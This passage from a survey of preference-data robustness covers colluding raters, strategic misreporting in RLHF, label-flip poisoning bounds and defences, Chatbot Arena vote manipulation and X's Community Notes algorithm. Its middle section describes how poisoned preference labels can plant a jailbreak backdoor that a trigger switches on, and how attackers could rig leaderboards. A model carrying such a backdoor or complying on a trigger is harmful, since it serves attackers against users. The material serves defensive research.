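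For $K$ possible labels, the agreement rates among honest raters fit a matrix of rank $K^2$, except on the diagonal, where each rater agrees perfectly with themselves. The algorithm estimates this matrix from the table of agreement rates and splits the raters into two groups according to how well their rates fit together. The developer then has to decide which group is honest, and can choose the larger one or the one that contains a person they already trust. The algorithm combines the other group's answers into a single set of labels, which it counts as one extra rater alongside the honest group.

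Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar treatment for honest raters who make the same mistakes, perhaps because they had the same training. In the earlier example, counting the three raters who always choose the longer answer as one rater would let the two who judge correctness outvote them.

With $K$ possible labels, the agreement method needs more than $K^2$ honest raters, which means at least five for a two-way choice and 26 for five labels. It also assumes that colluders can't see the honest raters' answers, whereas Steinhardt and colleagues allow them to. Its advantage is that it identifies suspect raters, but it has no theorem about how accurate the final labels will be.

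Traganitis and Giannakis tested the new method with 60 simulated raters, 5,000 items and three possible labels. The colluders gave the same wrong answer on half the items and the right answer on the rest. As their share grew, the accuracy of ordinary Dawid–Skene quickly fell to about 50%. The new method was the most robust of those tested when honest raters were in the majority. With one trusted rater, it was also the most robust at most of the higher colluder shares. The comparison included the method from Ma and Olshevsky (2020), *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, which was designed for crowds with an honest majority. The results were similar on six real datasets with simulated colluders added.

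Cautious colluders were harder to find. In one test, 30% of the raters colluded on some items and behaved like ordinary fallible raters on the rest. When they colluded on only a small share of items, the algorithm put all the raters in one group and detected no colluders.

### Too few ratings, too little overlap

MultiPref's 227 raters judged about 184 pairs each. At the hoped-for rate of 125 ratings per pair, each would have to judge more than half of the dataset's 10,461 pairs. The proven rate of 20,000 ratings per pair is impossible with 227 raters.

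Agreement rates are also hard to estimate from so little data. In the simulation above, two raters had about 200 items in common. In MultiPref, if pairs were assigned at random, two raters would share about three, so an estimated agreement rate would typically be off by almost 30 percentage points.

A reward model offers a partial way around this, because it reads the answers and can learn from raters who never judged the same pair. Hosseini and colleagues' raters had no pairs in common, but the method still distinguished reliable raters from hostile ones when most were reliable. Their proof that the data determines the reward, up to its direction, requires overlap, so it doesn't apply when raters share no pairs. Trusted checks would complement this approach. When the three hostile raters won, the learned reward pointed in the wrong direction, and a few checks would probably have revealed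 that.

Other theoretical work needs fewer ratings but has different requirements. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) covers pairwise comparisons with a method that needs only a constant number of checks by a trusted person, even if 80% of raters are hostile. If the reliable 20% are wrong 1% of the time, a wrong answer can attract at most 80.2% of votes, so any answer with more support must be right. When neither answer has that much support, the trusted person settles the question and the algorithm removes everyone who got it wrong, which is at least 19.8% of the crowd whichever answer is wrong. Five such checks would put the reliable raters in the majority.

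But the proof requires reliable raters to have an error rate below $\alpha/16$, which is 1.25% in this example. That is unrealistic for preferences. *Diverging Preferences* measured agreement between MultiPref raters at 0.268 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Checking each rater individually would be expensive. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many of a rater's labels an expert would have to inspect to tell whether the rater was judging carefully or often guessing. For three of the four preference datasets they studied, the expert would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater, even under optimistic assumptions. For MultiPref, 100 labels per rater would mean 22,700 inspections, more than twice the number of pairs. They note that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling. The manager in the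 2016 method avoids this cost by choosing between a few large groups instead of judging every individual.

### Who counts as reliable

The 2016 theorem defines an item's true quality as the rating the manager would give it. This suits Coyne's extension role, where raters stand in for the designers, but not cases where the raters' own preferences are supposed to count. If 60% of raters want brief answers and 40% want detailed ones, the method produces the ranking preferred by whichever group agrees with the manager, even if that group is the minority. It treats the other group as hostile, though neither is.

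*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) presents this as a useful feature. In its example, a company has product reviews from many customers and wants to know what students think, but the data doesn't record who is a student. The company hires some students to rate a few random products, and the algorithm uses their ratings to recover students' opinions of nearly all the products. This works even if all the other customers try to disguise what students think. A developer could likewise have members of a small community, rather than its own staff, do the checks.

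If each customer rates ten products and students make no errors, students need to be only slightly more than one in 1,024 customers. But a catalogue of 10,000 products would require on the order of 100 million customers even if each rated only two products, and students would then need to be more than a quarter of the total.

The checks also reflect the manager's own biases. A manager who likes flattery will choose the group of raters who like it too, and more checks by the same person won't help. A manager who checks the facts can choose a minority that resisted the flattery. But if every rater has the same bias, there is no better group to choose.

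A developer who doesn't want to decide whose judgment counts could keep the whole list of candidate rankings. Each ranking would show what some sizeable group of raters appears to want, though that group could be colluding.

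## Raters who misreport to steer the model

A rater can distort a model without belonging to a hostile group. Someone who wants shorter answers, and knows that most other raters don't, has a reason to exaggerate that preference. Ordinary pooled training rewards this because it ranks answers approximately by Borda count, which gives an answer one point each time a rater ranks it above another answer. Suppose three raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, and two rank them Y, X, Z. X gets 8 points, Y gets 7 and Z gets none. If the two raters falsely rank X last, X falls to 6 points and Y wins with 7.

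*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that estimate a separate reward for each rater and then combine these rewards. It assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's measurable features.

In an example adapted from theirs, one rater cares only about brevity and another only about sources. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, so its total value to the two raters is 1. Answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on sources, so its total is 0.75. A method that maximises the total picks A.

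The first rater can do better by claiming to dislike sources as much as they like brevity. A then seems worth nothing to them, so the apparent totals are 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, and the method picks B. To make this claim in preference data, the rater just has to choose answers with fewer sources more often than they would if they answered honestly.

MaxMin-RLHF has a similar weakness. It prioritizes whoever is worst off, so a rater can gain by appearing worse off than they are. In a second example with the same two answers, if the model has to choose just one, one rater's lie raises their own reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts the other rater's from 0.5 to 0.375.

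In theory, a single lying rater can eliminate almost all the benefit to everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case where one rater claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody cares about. The method treats the claim as true and picks an answer that is nearly worthless to everyone. The lie works only because the method lets one rater's claimed preference count as much as everyone else's combined, so a limit on each rater's weight would prevent this case.

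### The price of making honesty pay

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying, whatever the other raters do. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting from the 1970s, shows that a strategyproof voting rule with three or more possible winners must always pick the favorite of one fixed voter. Rules that use chance have only slightly more freedom.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem to RLHF. They prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases deliver only $1/k$ of the best possible total benefit.

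Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others. All ten also value a compromise answer at 0.99. The compromise gives a total benefit of 9.9, but a method that follows one rater picks that rater's favourite, for a total of 1. This is the worst case. If all ten had the same favourite, following one of them would lose no benefit.

To avoid this limit, the researchers add an assumption about which answers the model can give, and accept that raters will still have a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature, then takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method considers all the weights that fit each rater's choices reasonably well, and picks the model that does best under the least favourable of the resulting medians.

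Exaggerating raters can shift an average more easily than a median. Suppose five raters weight detail at −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1. If the first rater claims −10 instead, the average drops to −1, so the model would avoid detail, but the median stays at 1.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two guarantees are

$$\text{gain from lying}\lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},\qquad \text{loss of average benefit}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+\kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

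where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons each rater makes, and $k$ is the number of raters. The factor $\kappa$ is large when a rater's comparisons say little about some of the models that training could produce, while $\kappa^*$ concerns only the best model. More comparisons per rater reduce both the incentive to lie and the loss. Adding raters shrinks the first part of the loss but enlarges the second. To keep the second part constant when the number of raters doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons.

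The added assumption is that the model can vary every feature independently. Real answers bundle features, so raters can again gain by lying. Suppose three raters' true weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for brevity, and 0.4, 2 and 0 for sources. Using the median weights of 0.5 for brevity and 0.4 for sources, answer A from the earlier example beats B by 0.45 to 0.375. The first rater slightly prefers B and can make it win by claiming a weight of −1 for sources, which lowers the median for sources to 0.

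The second guarantee also requires the median to approach the average as the number of raters grows. That happens when preferences are symmetric, but not when a large minority has much more at stake. In the earlier example, where 55% of users gain 1 from an answer and 45% lose 10, the median is +1, so the method would choose the harmful answer regardless of the number of raters. Resistance to exaggeration is a disadvantage here, because the method treats a real strong preference the same as an exaggerated one.

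### How many labels an attacker needs

Some attackers want to plant a specific behaviour rather than shift the compromise between raters in their favour. Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), an early paper on this kind of attack, describes how false preference labels can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a trigger in the user's message switches on. In this case, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests in general.

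The amount of false data an attacker needs depends on how much honest data it must outweigh. Suppose 700 of 1,000 raters prefer A to B. An attacker who can add votes needs 401 to put B ahead. An attacker who can change existing votes needs only 201, because each change removes an honest vote and adds a false one. With ten times as many honest votes, split in the same proportions, both attackers need about ten times as many false ones.

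Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study the first kind of attack for whole models. Their attacker knows the training method and all the honest data, and can write answers with any combination of features. They prove upper bounds on the number of false pairs needed to bring the trained model close to a chosen target. For both RLHF and DPO, these bounds grow in proportion to the amount of honest data.

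An upper bound shows how many false pairs are enough, not how many are necessary. For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Ignoring rounding, it is

$$\text{false pairs needed}\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\big(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert-\sqrt{\epsilon}\big)^2-n$$

where $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the parameters of the target and starting models, $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on changing the parameters, $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error and $n$ is now the number of honest pairs. With $\lambda=1$, a distance of 10 and almost no tolerance, the bound is about 360 minus the number of honest pairs. Once there are more than 360 honest pairs, it rules nothing out.

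Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to steer, relative to RLHF, as the target gets further from the starting model. Their comparison relies on this lower bound, so it is informative only for small datasets or very distant targets. They argue that real attackers' targets are usually distant.

The second kind of attack is the subject of Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. They consider an attacker who can only reverse existing labels, and a simplified DPO model that learns one weight for each of a fixed set of features. In this model, reversing a label always changes the gradient (the direction and size of the next training adjustment) by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The number of reversals must satisfy

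$$\text{flips}\;\ge\;\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

Here $g^\dagger$ measures how strongly the honest data pulls the model away from the attacker's target, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error, and $2\beta$ is the most one flip can contribute. If the honest data's pull per pair is 10% of that maximum, the attacker must flip at least 10% of the labels. If it is 1%, the minimum drops to 1%, so no single percentage is a safe threshold for every dataset.

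The 2025 result gives an upper bound, proportional to the size of the original dataset, on how much data an attacker needs to add. An attack that adds less could still work, although Yang and colleagues cite the result as showing that the proportional amount is necessary. Their own lower bound better supports a minimum, but only for attacks that flip labels.

They also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. These depend on whether the flips push in similar directions. The combined effect of 100 flips is 100 times that of one flip if they all push in exactly the same direction, but only ten times if they push at right angles to one another, so a varied dataset is harder to attack.

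Their tests on real preference data were small. They flipped seven of 50 labels (14%) in one test and ten of 401 (2.5%) in the other, and used the effect of those flips as the target. Their algorithms then had to find which labels to flip to reach it. In the smaller test, both algorithms found all seven, and the resulting model was about 19 times further from the honestly trained model than from the target. Because each target came from known flips, a successful attack was certain to exist, so these percentages don't show how much data an attacker would have to flip to produce a harmful behaviour.

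These attackers also know far more than a paid rater, who sees only the pairs assigned to them and can't choose which labels to flip across the whole dataset. InstructGPT had about 40 contractors, so each supplied about 2.5% of the labels on average. That could be too little to change a common behaviour, which many honest labels support. A backdoor may need far fewer false labels, because the trigger rarely appears in honest data and few honest labels would counteract the false ones.

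### Removing the most influential pairs

Yang, Xu and Lai, who developed the label-flip attack, also propose a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026). They assume that an attacker flips at most $K$ labels, and that the developer knows this limit but doesn't know which labels are false and has no trusted checks.

Trim-K gives each pair a score $s$ for how much flipping its label could change the training gradient. The score depends on how different the two answers' features are, so flipping the label doesn't affect it. Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

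With the pairs ranked by score and $N$ pairs in total, the gradient after an attack differs from that of ordinary DPO on honest data by at most

$$\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

The first fraction accounts for the useful data that trimming discards, and the second for the flipped labels that remain. This formula doesn't show that trimming helps, because the guarantee for Trim-K is weaker than the one for doing nothing. Without any defence, $K$ flips can change the gradient by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}/N$, which is already part of the first fraction. Yang and colleagues also give a tighter guarantee, but calculating it requires the honest labels.

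The experiments are more informative. The researchers trained simple models on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, after flipping 30% of the labels. They measured each model's distance from one trained on the original labels, so lower numbers are better. In the second row of the table, all three methods include a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Labels flipped | All pairs kept | Trim-K | Soft version |
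|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the highest scores | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Those chosen to reach a particular target | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

The improvement in the first row is large because the attacker flips the kind of pair that Trim-K removes. Against the targeted attack, trimming reduced the distance by only 9%.

Yang and colleagues describe 30% as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are. On three datasets, the versions with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20–30% of labels were false. With fewer false labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack, which is a serious drawback for a developer worried about one or two dishonest contractors. The developer also has to guess $K$. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards or weakens more of the honest data.

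### Treating wrong labels as outliers

In 2024, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, proposed R3M, which doesn't require a known number of false labels. It adds a correction $\delta_i$ to the Bradley–Terry formula for each pair and minimises

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l+\delta_i)+\lambda|\delta_i|$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. A large correction lets the reward model explain a surprising label as an error instead of changing the scores to fit it. The penalty $\lambda$ discourages corrections, so most should be zero if most labels are sound.

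This limits how strongly any one label can pull on the scores. In ordinary training, a label pulls with strength 0.5 if the model scores the two answers equally, and 0.95 if the model scores the rejected answer three points higher. With $\lambda=0.2$, both labels pull with strength 0.2. A false label still pulls the scores in the wrong direction, but it no longer pulls harder because the model strongly disagrees with it.

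The same limit makes R3M exaggerate majority preferences. If 70% of raters prefer A, ordinary Bradley–Terry training predicts that 70% will choose A. R3M with $\lambda=0.2$ predicts 91%, because it treats many of the minority's votes as outliers. This is useful if the minority is malicious, but it hides a real disagreement if its members have different needs.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the estimated rewards remain accurate if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A dishonest rater who supplies a fixed share of the labels would break this condition. The proof also sets the penalty so high that every correction is zero, which turns R3M into ordinary Bradley–Terry training. The theorem therefore shows that a few false labels do limited damage, but not that R3M reduces that damage.

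Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on two human preference datasets without adding any errors, then used Claude 3 Sonnet to compare the results with the starting model. With DPO, the trained model won 57.2% of comparisons on dialogue and 60.0% on summaries. Adding R3M raised these figures to 63.5% and 62.3%. The dialogue figures have margins of error of three to four points, so the gain on dialogue is uncertain. A simpler method that trained once, filtered the data and trained again reached 63.2% on summaries but required twice the computation.

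R3M also beat DPO when the researchers flipped up to 20% of the labels at random. They didn't test language models against an attacker who chose which labels to flip. In the closest test, which used simulated robots, they flipped the labels on the pairs with the clearest correct answers. R3M did better than ordinary training at the higher levels of corruption, but not when about 6% of the labels were wrong.

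### Paying raters to be careful

A developer can give raters a reason to label better instead of repairing the data afterward. Liu and colleagues, who calculated how many of a rater's labels an expert would have to inspect, also study bonuses. In their model, a rater judges a share $\eta$ of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. Careful work takes effort, which the developer can't observe directly.

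The company could pay raters for agreeing with an expert, but agreement is a weak signal when people's tastes differ. Suppose 70% of people prefer one answer in each pair, and both the rater and the expert are typical of the population. A rater who judges every pair carefully agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees 56.4% of the time.

Liu and colleagues propose showing raters some pairs twice and paying them for consistency. If a careful rater repeats the same answer 95% of the time, a rater who guesses on a fifth of the pairs repeats it 86% of the time. A gap of nine points is much easier to detect than one of less than two. But the advantage disappears if careful raters also change their answers. If each rater chose the more popular answer 70% of the time, independently on every viewing, even careful raters would match their earlier choices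 only 58% of the time.

The researchers compare two ways of turning the score into pay. One gives a fixed bonus to raters who pass a threshold, while the other raises pay steadily with the score. With $n$ monitored pairs, the company's loss compared with observing effort perfectly shrinks as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}\ \text{for the fixed bonus},\qquad \frac{1}{n}\ \text{for steadily rising pay}$$

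Increasing the monitored pairs from 100 to 400 cuts the first loss to about 44% of its previous size and the second to 25%. No contract can improve on the second rate. These are mathematical results, and Liu and colleagues don't report paying real raters under either scheme.

The scheme assumes that raters are careless, not hostile. A rater with a fixed hostile aim would earn the full bonus because repeated questions can't expose them. Paying raters for agreeing with an expert could discourage this, but it would also reward honest raters for guessing the expert's opinion instead of reporting their own. Other researchers have designed payments that make truthful reporting the best choice even for raters who want to influence the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

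### False votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena hides the names of the two models until a visitor has voted, and ranks models by Bradley–Terry score. Developers have a commercial interest in the ranking, and some of the votes also end up in training data.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple statistics about the wording of an answer could identify its model with more than 95% accuracy, which undermines the anonymity meant to stop voters from favouring a particular model. The researchers, who worked with Arena's developers, then modelled an attack on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes. The simulated attacker voted only when the target model seemed to be present.

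| Change in ranking | Model's existing votes | False votes needed | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd down to 4th | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took false votes equal to less than 0.2% of all votes on the site, but nearly 7% of that model's own votes. False votes that make up a small share of a dataset can have a large effect when an attacker concentrates them on one target. The attacker needed far more conversations than votes because Arena chooses models at random and the target rarely appeared.

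The researchers estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if there were no defences, almost all of it for building the tool that identifies models. Arena already had protection against bots, limits on how often people could vote, and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to distinguish people from software. The researchers also suggested ignoring repeated questions, which would force an attacker to prepare a new one for each conversation at about $2.20 each. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first would then cost about $450,000. This defence would be weaker against a developer promoting its own model, which could carry a hidden watermark that makes every answer recognisable.

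Looking for unusual voting patterns is less reliable. In the simulations, a check against normal behaviour caught attackers who voted at random when their target was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed the latter, because their votes followed the alterations, but it also gave honest visitors a less accurate ranking. The researchers acknowledge that no defence would stop a wealthy attacker who hired many real people to vote, a problem that also arises with coordinated raters in Community Notes.

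In January 2025, Arena's developers said in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. The poisoning attacks in the other studies are also theoretical or experimental, and none of those papers documents paid raters deliberately steering a released model. A careful attempt would be hard to recognise from the labels, since a few false votes can look just like an honest minority's preferences.

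## Community Notes: requiring agreement across viewpoints

On the social network X, volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, usually with a link to a source. Since July 2025, AI programs run by volunteers have also written some notes. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm uses these ratings to decide whether to show the note to everyone who sees the post.

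Volunteers need an account at least six months old and a verified phone number, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). They can write notes only after their ratings have matched the final outcome of at least five notes, according to *Community Notes by X*, an outsider's guide to the algorithm. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that by March 2025, 1.15 million people had given 135 million ratings to 1.88 million notes. About three-quarters of the ratings concerned political posts.

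### Why 84% support was not enough

The system began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot on what was then Twitter. At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", so the result depended on who chose to rate it. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the Twitter team's paper on the system that replaced this rule, cites evidence that contributors tended to seek out posts from the other political side. If most of a note's raters dislike the post's author, the note can reach 84% without any support from the author's side.

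The platform also publishes its ratings and code, so anyone organising votes can see exactly what a note needs to be shown. In *The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues), an interview with the team, Baxter gives this openness as a reason "you can't just naively add up the votes".

On 28 February 2022, the team switched to a bridging algorithm, which counts support for a note only to the extent that it comes from raters who usually disagree with each other. A banner told raters that a note now required "agreement between contributors who have sometimes disagreed in their past ratings".

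### A line through the ratings

The algorithm converts the three possible ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0. It then predicts the rating that rater $u$ will give note $n$:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a global mean, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency, $f_u$ is the rater's viewpoint and $f_n$ is the note's viewpoint. The note intercept, $i_n$, serves as the note's score. The algorithm estimates all of these from the ratings, without using the note's text or anyone's political party.

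For a single note, $i_n$ and $f_n$ are fixed, so the predicted rating, minus $\mu$ and the rater's leniency, is a straight line when plotted against the rater's viewpoint $f_u$. The slope of the line is the note's viewpoint $f_n$, and its height at the centre, where $f_u=0$, is the note intercept $i_n$.

Suppose 20 raters have a viewpoint of −1, 80 have a viewpoint of +1, and $\mu$ plus leniency is 0.2 for each rater. Two notes get the same number of "helpful" ratings, and the remaining raters for each note rate it "not helpful".

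| | Helpful ratings at −1 | Helpful ratings at +1 | Overall | Slope | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praised by one camp | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Praised by both | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0 | 0.6 |

A note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear, so only the second note does. If another 1,000 raters at +1 call the first note helpful, its support rises to 98%, well above the 84% the old rule required. But the line already predicts a rating of 1 at +1, so it doesn't move, and the intercept stays at 0.3.

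A note with an intercept of −0.08 or lower gets the label "not helpful", and one between the two thresholds gets "needs more ratings". The slope of a published note must also be less than 0.5 in either direction. This condition is useful because the ratings don't fully determine where the centre is. Moving the centre by 0.4 toward the camp that likes the first note would raise the note's intercept from 0.3 to 0.5 without changing any prediction, but its slope would still be 0.5, so it would still fail.

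Reversing the sign of every viewpoint leaves the note intercepts unchanged, so the algorithm doesn't need to identify which camp is reliable. In BoRaEM, the method that gives each rater a competence, reversing every sign also reverses the ranking.

In practice, the axis is political. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. In all 13 countries they studied, the axis matched the main political divide among X users.

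### What the penalties do

To fit the model, the algorithm minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values:

$$\sum (r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2+0.15\,(i_u^2+i_n^2+\mu^2)+0.03\,(f_u^2+f_n^2)$$

The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the algorithm explains as much of the ratings as it can by viewpoint before giving a note credit for being helpful. Suppose only the camp at +1 rates a note, and everyone there calls it helpful. With the same 0.2 as before, the ratings determine only the sum of the note's intercept and slope, which is 0.8. The total penalty is lowest when the intercept is 0.13 and the slope is 0.67. The note therefore fails both tests, however many more raters from that camp approve of it.

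The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, works out the size of this effect. Let $\bar r$ be a note's mean residual, the average amount by which its ratings exceed what the raters' leniency and viewpoints predict. With $k$ ratings, the note intercept is

$$i_n=\bar r\cdot\frac{k}{k+8.97}$$

This is the average residual the note would have if about nine more people had rated it and their residuals were all zero. To reach the threshold of 0.40, a note therefore needs nine ratings if its mean residual is 0.8, 18 if it is 0.6, and 72 if it is 0.45.

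An additional favourable rating can lower a note's score. For example, a note with 18 ratings and a mean residual of 0.6 has an intercept of 0.400. If a lenient rater then rates it helpful, but the model had predicted a rating of 0.7 from this person, the residual is only 0.3. The intercept falls to 0.397, just below the threshold.

Wojcik and colleagues chose heavy penalties because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one. In their 2022 data, the average note had only ten ratings, so a few lucky or coordinated votes could have made a poor note look good. But the delay in showing notes is often permanent. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met the main conditions except the 0.40 threshold. About a third had a high enough mean residual and lacked only enough ratings. Of those at least six months old, 44% had received no ratings from established raters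 after the first day.

After the first fit, the algorithm removes some raters and fits the model again. The 2022 version kept only raters whose early ratings matched the provisional outcome at least 66% of the time, and it also excluded people who had written poor notes. These filters removed about half of all raters and ratings. *Community Notes by X* objects that the matching requirement gives people two contradictory tasks, rating notes honestly and predicting what others will think. The requirement is also a version of the reliability score from earlier methods, except that raters have to match a verdict that both camps support instead of a simple majority.

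### Accuracy and effects on readers

Evidence on the accuracy of notes is encouraging but narrow. In a study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Political claims may be harder to check than vaccine claims, which often have a published answer. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cautions that notes frequently rely on the work of professional fact-checkers, although Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found direct links to fact-checking organisations in only 3.5% of proposed notes.

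*Fact-check?* (2026) offers broader but less direct evidence from 19,042 posts that people had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. Of the posts Grok judged false, 25.4% received a note flagging a problem, and 27.5% of those had such a note displayed. That means about 7% of the posts judged false had a displayed note flagging a problem, compared with about 1.6% of the posts judged true. The displayed notes on posts judged true may not all be mistakes, since 37% of them addressed context or side details without disputing the main claim.

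Wojcik and colleagues tested the effect on readers by showing Twitter users potentially misleading posts with or without a note. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. But the team used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to inflate the measured effect of the one chosen. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction for the chosen algorithm was about 26%. That survey also included notes that scored too low for public display, which could explain part of the fall from 41%.

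The reduction in April did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, but nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. In December, bridging had improved ratings over the other selection methods by about ten percentage points among Republicans and about three among Democrats, which narrowed the gap between the parties but did not close it.

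Notes also reduce sharing. In a randomised trial on Twitter, people who could see the notes on posts were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet those posts. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) compared the spread of 237,180 posts, before and after each received a note, with the spread expected without one. They estimate that notes reduced later reposting by 61.2% on average.

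That figure covers only reposts made after the note appeared. Laprevotte cites findings that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If a note cuts the remaining fifth by 61.2%, total engagement falls by only about 12%. This rough calculation combines different studies, but it helps explain why another study cited by Laprevotte found limited reductions in engagement with misinformation across the platform.

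### Nine in ten notes never appear

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 11.97% of notes flagging a post as misleading became visible. The algorithm rejected another 2.81% as unhelpful and left the remaining 85.22% undecided. Laprevotte puts the share published at 9%, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports a share of around 10% and falling. Meta, which uses a related system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has reported publishing 6%.

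Baxter points out that some of these notes should stay hidden because not all are accurate or well written. Several people may also write notes on the same post, which needs only one. But duplicates can't explain most of the shortfall, because in research that Laprevotte cites, 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never had any note displayed.

The notes that do appear often come late. Between January and March 2025, the median delay before a note became visible was 4 hours and 47 minutes from its submission, but 15 hours and 17 minutes from the original post. Much of the delay therefore came before anyone had written the note, and a faster algorithm can't remove that part. The mean delay from the post is longer, about 26 hours, because some notes take days. By comparison, a post typically gets half of its reposts within about six hours.

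Notes on divisive subjects appear less often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

For notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, the share was 39%. These comparisons don't show how many good election notes the algorithm held back, because people may also write worse notes about elections than about scams. Still, the formula would produce this pattern, because a note that divides raters by viewpoint gets a steep line, and its score depends on the line's height at the centre.

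### Raters before and after the change

Bridging may also change how people rate. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared English-language notes from the eight months before the switch with notes from the seven months after it, fitting the same bridging model to both periods. Raters' viewpoints formed two distinct clusters before the switch, and these clusters became less distinct after it.

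They also built a network that linked raters to the authors whose notes they consistently liked or disliked. Negative links rose from 32% to 39% of the total, so people became more critical of one another. But the network split less cleanly into two hostile camps, as its score fell from 0.740 to 0.649 on a measure where 0 means no more division than chance. Both patterns also held among people who contributed in both periods.

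One explanation is that raters learned to judge notes less by party because one-sided support no longer got a note published. The study can't establish this, since the new rule applied to everyone at once and left no comparison group. The number of raters also doubled, from 6,155 to 12,813. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began four days before the switch, and new subjects could have divided raters differently under either rule. Bertani and colleagues suggest that the extra criticism has another cause, which is that contributors earn the right to write notes by matching the final verdicts, and spotting a flaw in a note takes less effort than verifying its sources.

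The study found no clear improvement in the notes contributors wrote. Ten independent people judged each of 160 notes, half from each period. The average helpfulness score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. The study drew the notes at random, whether or not either algorithm would have displayed them, so the result doesn't measure how well bridging selected notes.

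### Publishing by precedent

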